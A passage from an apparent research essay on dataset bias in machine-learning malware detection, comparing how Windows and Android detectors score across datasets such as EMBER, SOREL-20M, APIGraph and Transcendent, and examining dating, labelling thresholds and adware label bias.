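Vieira and colleagues blame differences between the datasets, change over time and disguised files. Change over time is an unlikely cause here. The detector was trained on EMBER, whose files date from 2018 or earlier, and BODMAS, which begins in August 2019. According to their table, SOREL-20M ends in April 2019, so its test files, the latest part of the collection, fall about in the middle of the training period. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector also did almost as well on TRITIUM as on its own data, although TRITIUM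 is from 2022.

The most likely cause is how the datasets were built, including where the files came from and how the collectors labelled them. Part of the loss could also be technical. *Knowledge-Based Dataset for Training PE Malware Detection Models* notes very minor differences between the measurements in SOREL-20M and EMBER, and a detector might react to those as an image network reacts to file compression.

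When Vieira and colleagues added ERMDS to the training data, the same kind of detector did almost as well as before on held-out files, with an AUC of 99.82. But on SOREL-20M its AUC fell from 94.92 to 65.42, and the share of malware it caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 35% to 6%. Khosla and colleagues had found that pooling datasets could also hurt car classifiers, though by much less.

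Most of this doesn't show in the F1 column. On ERMDS the detector was barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 55, but its F1 was 83.73%. Vieira and colleagues report F1 at the threshold that makes it highest, and if 72% of the files are malware, a program that flags everything has an F1 of 83.5%. Their malware and benign counts for ERMDS must have been swapped, because no detector with that AUC could get close to that F1 if only 28% of the files were malware.

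### Two Android datasets that disagree

For Android, Chow and colleagues compared the APIGraph and Transcendent datasets, which both cover 2014 to 2018 and follow the three constraints from 2019. They tested five detectors on four pairs of successive years in each dataset, and on two pairs in their own dataset of 159,839 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023. The table shows the mean AUT and its standard deviation.

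| Detector | APIGraph | Transcendent | Google Play, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCC | 0.90 ± 0.02 | 0.71 ± 0.07 | 0.59 ± 0.03 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.89 ± 0.03 | 0.68 ± 0.11 | 0.47 ± 0.11 |
| DREBIN | 0.86 ± 0.04 | 0.70 ± 0.06 | 0.53 ± 0.04 |
| RAMDA | 0.73 ± 0.09 | 0.57 ± 0.11 | 0.30 ± 0.08 |
| MalScan | 0.72 ± 0.09 | 0.56 ± 0.16 | 0.57 ± 0.08 |

(Another version of the paper has DREBIN at 0.72 on Transcendent.)

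Every detector scored 0.16 to 0.21 lower on Transcendent than on APIGraph, so a reader who saw only one set of results would misjudge how well Android malware detection works. But the detectors rank almost the same on both datasets. Only DREBIN and DeepDrebin swap places, and their scores are close on both. The ranking is less stable on the newer apps, where MalScan rises from last to second.

Chow and colleagues looked at five possible reasons for differences like these. One is the mismatch between APIGraph's goodware and malware sources, which the market experiment showed can greatly inflate scores. The other four explain less of the gap.

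APIGraph dates an app by when someone first submitted it to VirusTotal, while Transcendent uses the date the app's code file was last modified. When Chow and colleagues sorted each dataset by the other's kind of date, most apps hardly moved, so the choice of date can't account for the gap.

They think both kinds of date are wrong, however, because an app can reach a store long after its developer built it. They prefer the publication date or, if that is unavailable, the date when AndroZoo downloaded the app, which for Google Play is typically five days later. They sorted Transcendent by download date, trained the detectors on apps from 2016 and tested them on apps from 2017 and 2018. All five detectors declined more during 2017 and early 2018 than they had with the original dates, so some earlier studies may have understated concept drift.

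Download dates also have problems. The five-day figure applies only to Google Play, which carried about half of Transcendent's malware. AndroZoo added none of the dataset's apps in 2015, so its dates partly reflect when the crawlers were running.

DREBIN scored 0.90, 0.87, 0.87 and 0.80 on APIGraph's four pairs of years, and 0.69, 0.67, 0.79 and 0.64 on Transcendent's. Lucky time splits are unlikely to explain the gap, because DREBIN scored higher on APIGraph every time.

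APIGraph labels an app as malware if at least 15 scanners flag it, while Transcendent requires only four. About 14% of the flagged apps in AndroZoo meet the higher threshold, compared with 44% for the lower one. The higher threshold hardly changed the mix of malware families, but it changed the mix of sources, because apps with many detections are more likely to come from VirusShare. Lowering APIGraph's threshold to four barely changed one strong detector's score.

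Chow and colleagues calculated how many apps a dataset needs to represent every month from 2014 to 2018 with a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points at 99% confidence. It should have about 6,500 apps a month, including 650 malware apps. The total for the five years is 389,920 apps. APIGraph has 241,611 apps from those years and Transcendent has 259,230. Both are too small by about the same amount, so size doesn't explain why they differ.

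By elimination, the source mismatch is probably the main cause. Chow and colleagues didn't confirm this by replacing APIGraph's malware with apps from Google Play and measuring how much of the gap closed. They compared how well detectors did when trained and tested on the same dataset, and an easy dataset gives high scores that way, as Caltech-101 did. Training on one dataset and testing on the other would have been closer to the 2011 test.

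### Dating Windows files

Windows programs are harder to date than Android apps, because no equivalent of AndroZoo records when they appeared. For their benchmark, Ponte and colleagues trained 30 detectors on EMBER's files from 2017 and earlier, and tested them on Speakeasy, a dataset collected in 2022. They wanted to sort the Speakeasy files into periods from 2019 to 2022.

Of the roughly 43,500 usable files, about 14,100 were on VirusTotal, and only about 2,300 had a date when they were first seen in use. The dates of first submission did not help either, because for 45% of the files that had one, it was later than the date on which the Speakeasy collectors already had the file.

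Ponte and colleagues fell back on the date that the build tool writes into the program, and discarded files with impossible dates. Malware authors can change this date, so a file marked 2019 may well be from 2021.

The best detector had an F1 of 0.99 on EMBER and an average of 0.78 on Speakeasy. MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, fell from 0.99 to 0.52. Ponte and colleagues treat the Speakeasy score as a measure of how well a detector holds up over time, but the two datasets come from different collectors, so some of the loss may be ordinary dataset bias. The 0.99 scores also come from a random split, which ignores time order.

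The scores of the six best detectors also went up and down from period to period instead of falling steadily. This could mean that the dates are wrong, that some periods have too few files, or that drift isn't the main problem. The experiment has no Speakeasy files from 2017 to test on, so it can't separate the effect of time from the effect of changing datasets.

### Too few datasets, or too few that match?

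Researchers can now repeat Torralba and Efros's 2011 experiment on Windows files, so the claim that malware has "fewer benchmarks" is out of date if it means there are too few datasets to compare. It was reasonable in 2019. Vieira and colleagues have run much of the experiment and found the kind of drop in performance that Torralba and Efros found with cars. A full version would train a separate detector on each dataset and test it on all the others.

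It is easier to argue that too few malware datasets are comparable than that too few exist. In *Dataset Bias in Android Malware Detection*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2022) compared five widely used collections of Android malware and found that the collections define malware differently. MalGenome and Drebin leave out adware (apps that show users excessive advertisements). In RmvDroid, a collection of apps Google removed from its store, 79% of the malware is adware. A detector trained on Drebin could do badly on RmvDroid simply because it learned a different definition.

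This is label bias, and it is far more serious than the differences in wording between image datasets because it affects four fifths of the positive class. Researchers could still compare the two collections if they removed the adware, or relabeled both by the same rule, before testing.

The test procedure matters as much as the data. Patel and colleagues combined goodware from EMBER with malware from VirusShare, and split the malware so that no family was in both the training and the test set. A detector that used EMBER's measurements was 99.64% accurate on an ordinary split and 72.80% accurate on the hardest of their splits. Two researchers with identical files could therefore report very different results, and adding more datasets would not remove that difference.

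Some malware datasets overlap too much for a cross-dataset test to be very useful. According to Lin and colleagues, AMD contains many of the same apps as MalGenome and Drebin, and the later KronoDroid combines Drebin, AMD and VirusShare. A detector trained on Drebin and tested on AMD would be tested on some of the apps it was trained on.

The datasets' labels overlap even more than their files. Almost all of these datasets rely on VirusTotal's scanners, so if the scanners miss some kind of malware, every dataset may count it as goodware. A detector trained on one dataset could then perform just as well on another and still misclassify that malware. MalGenome wasn't labeled by scanner votes, but the security reports used to build it also came from antivirus companies.
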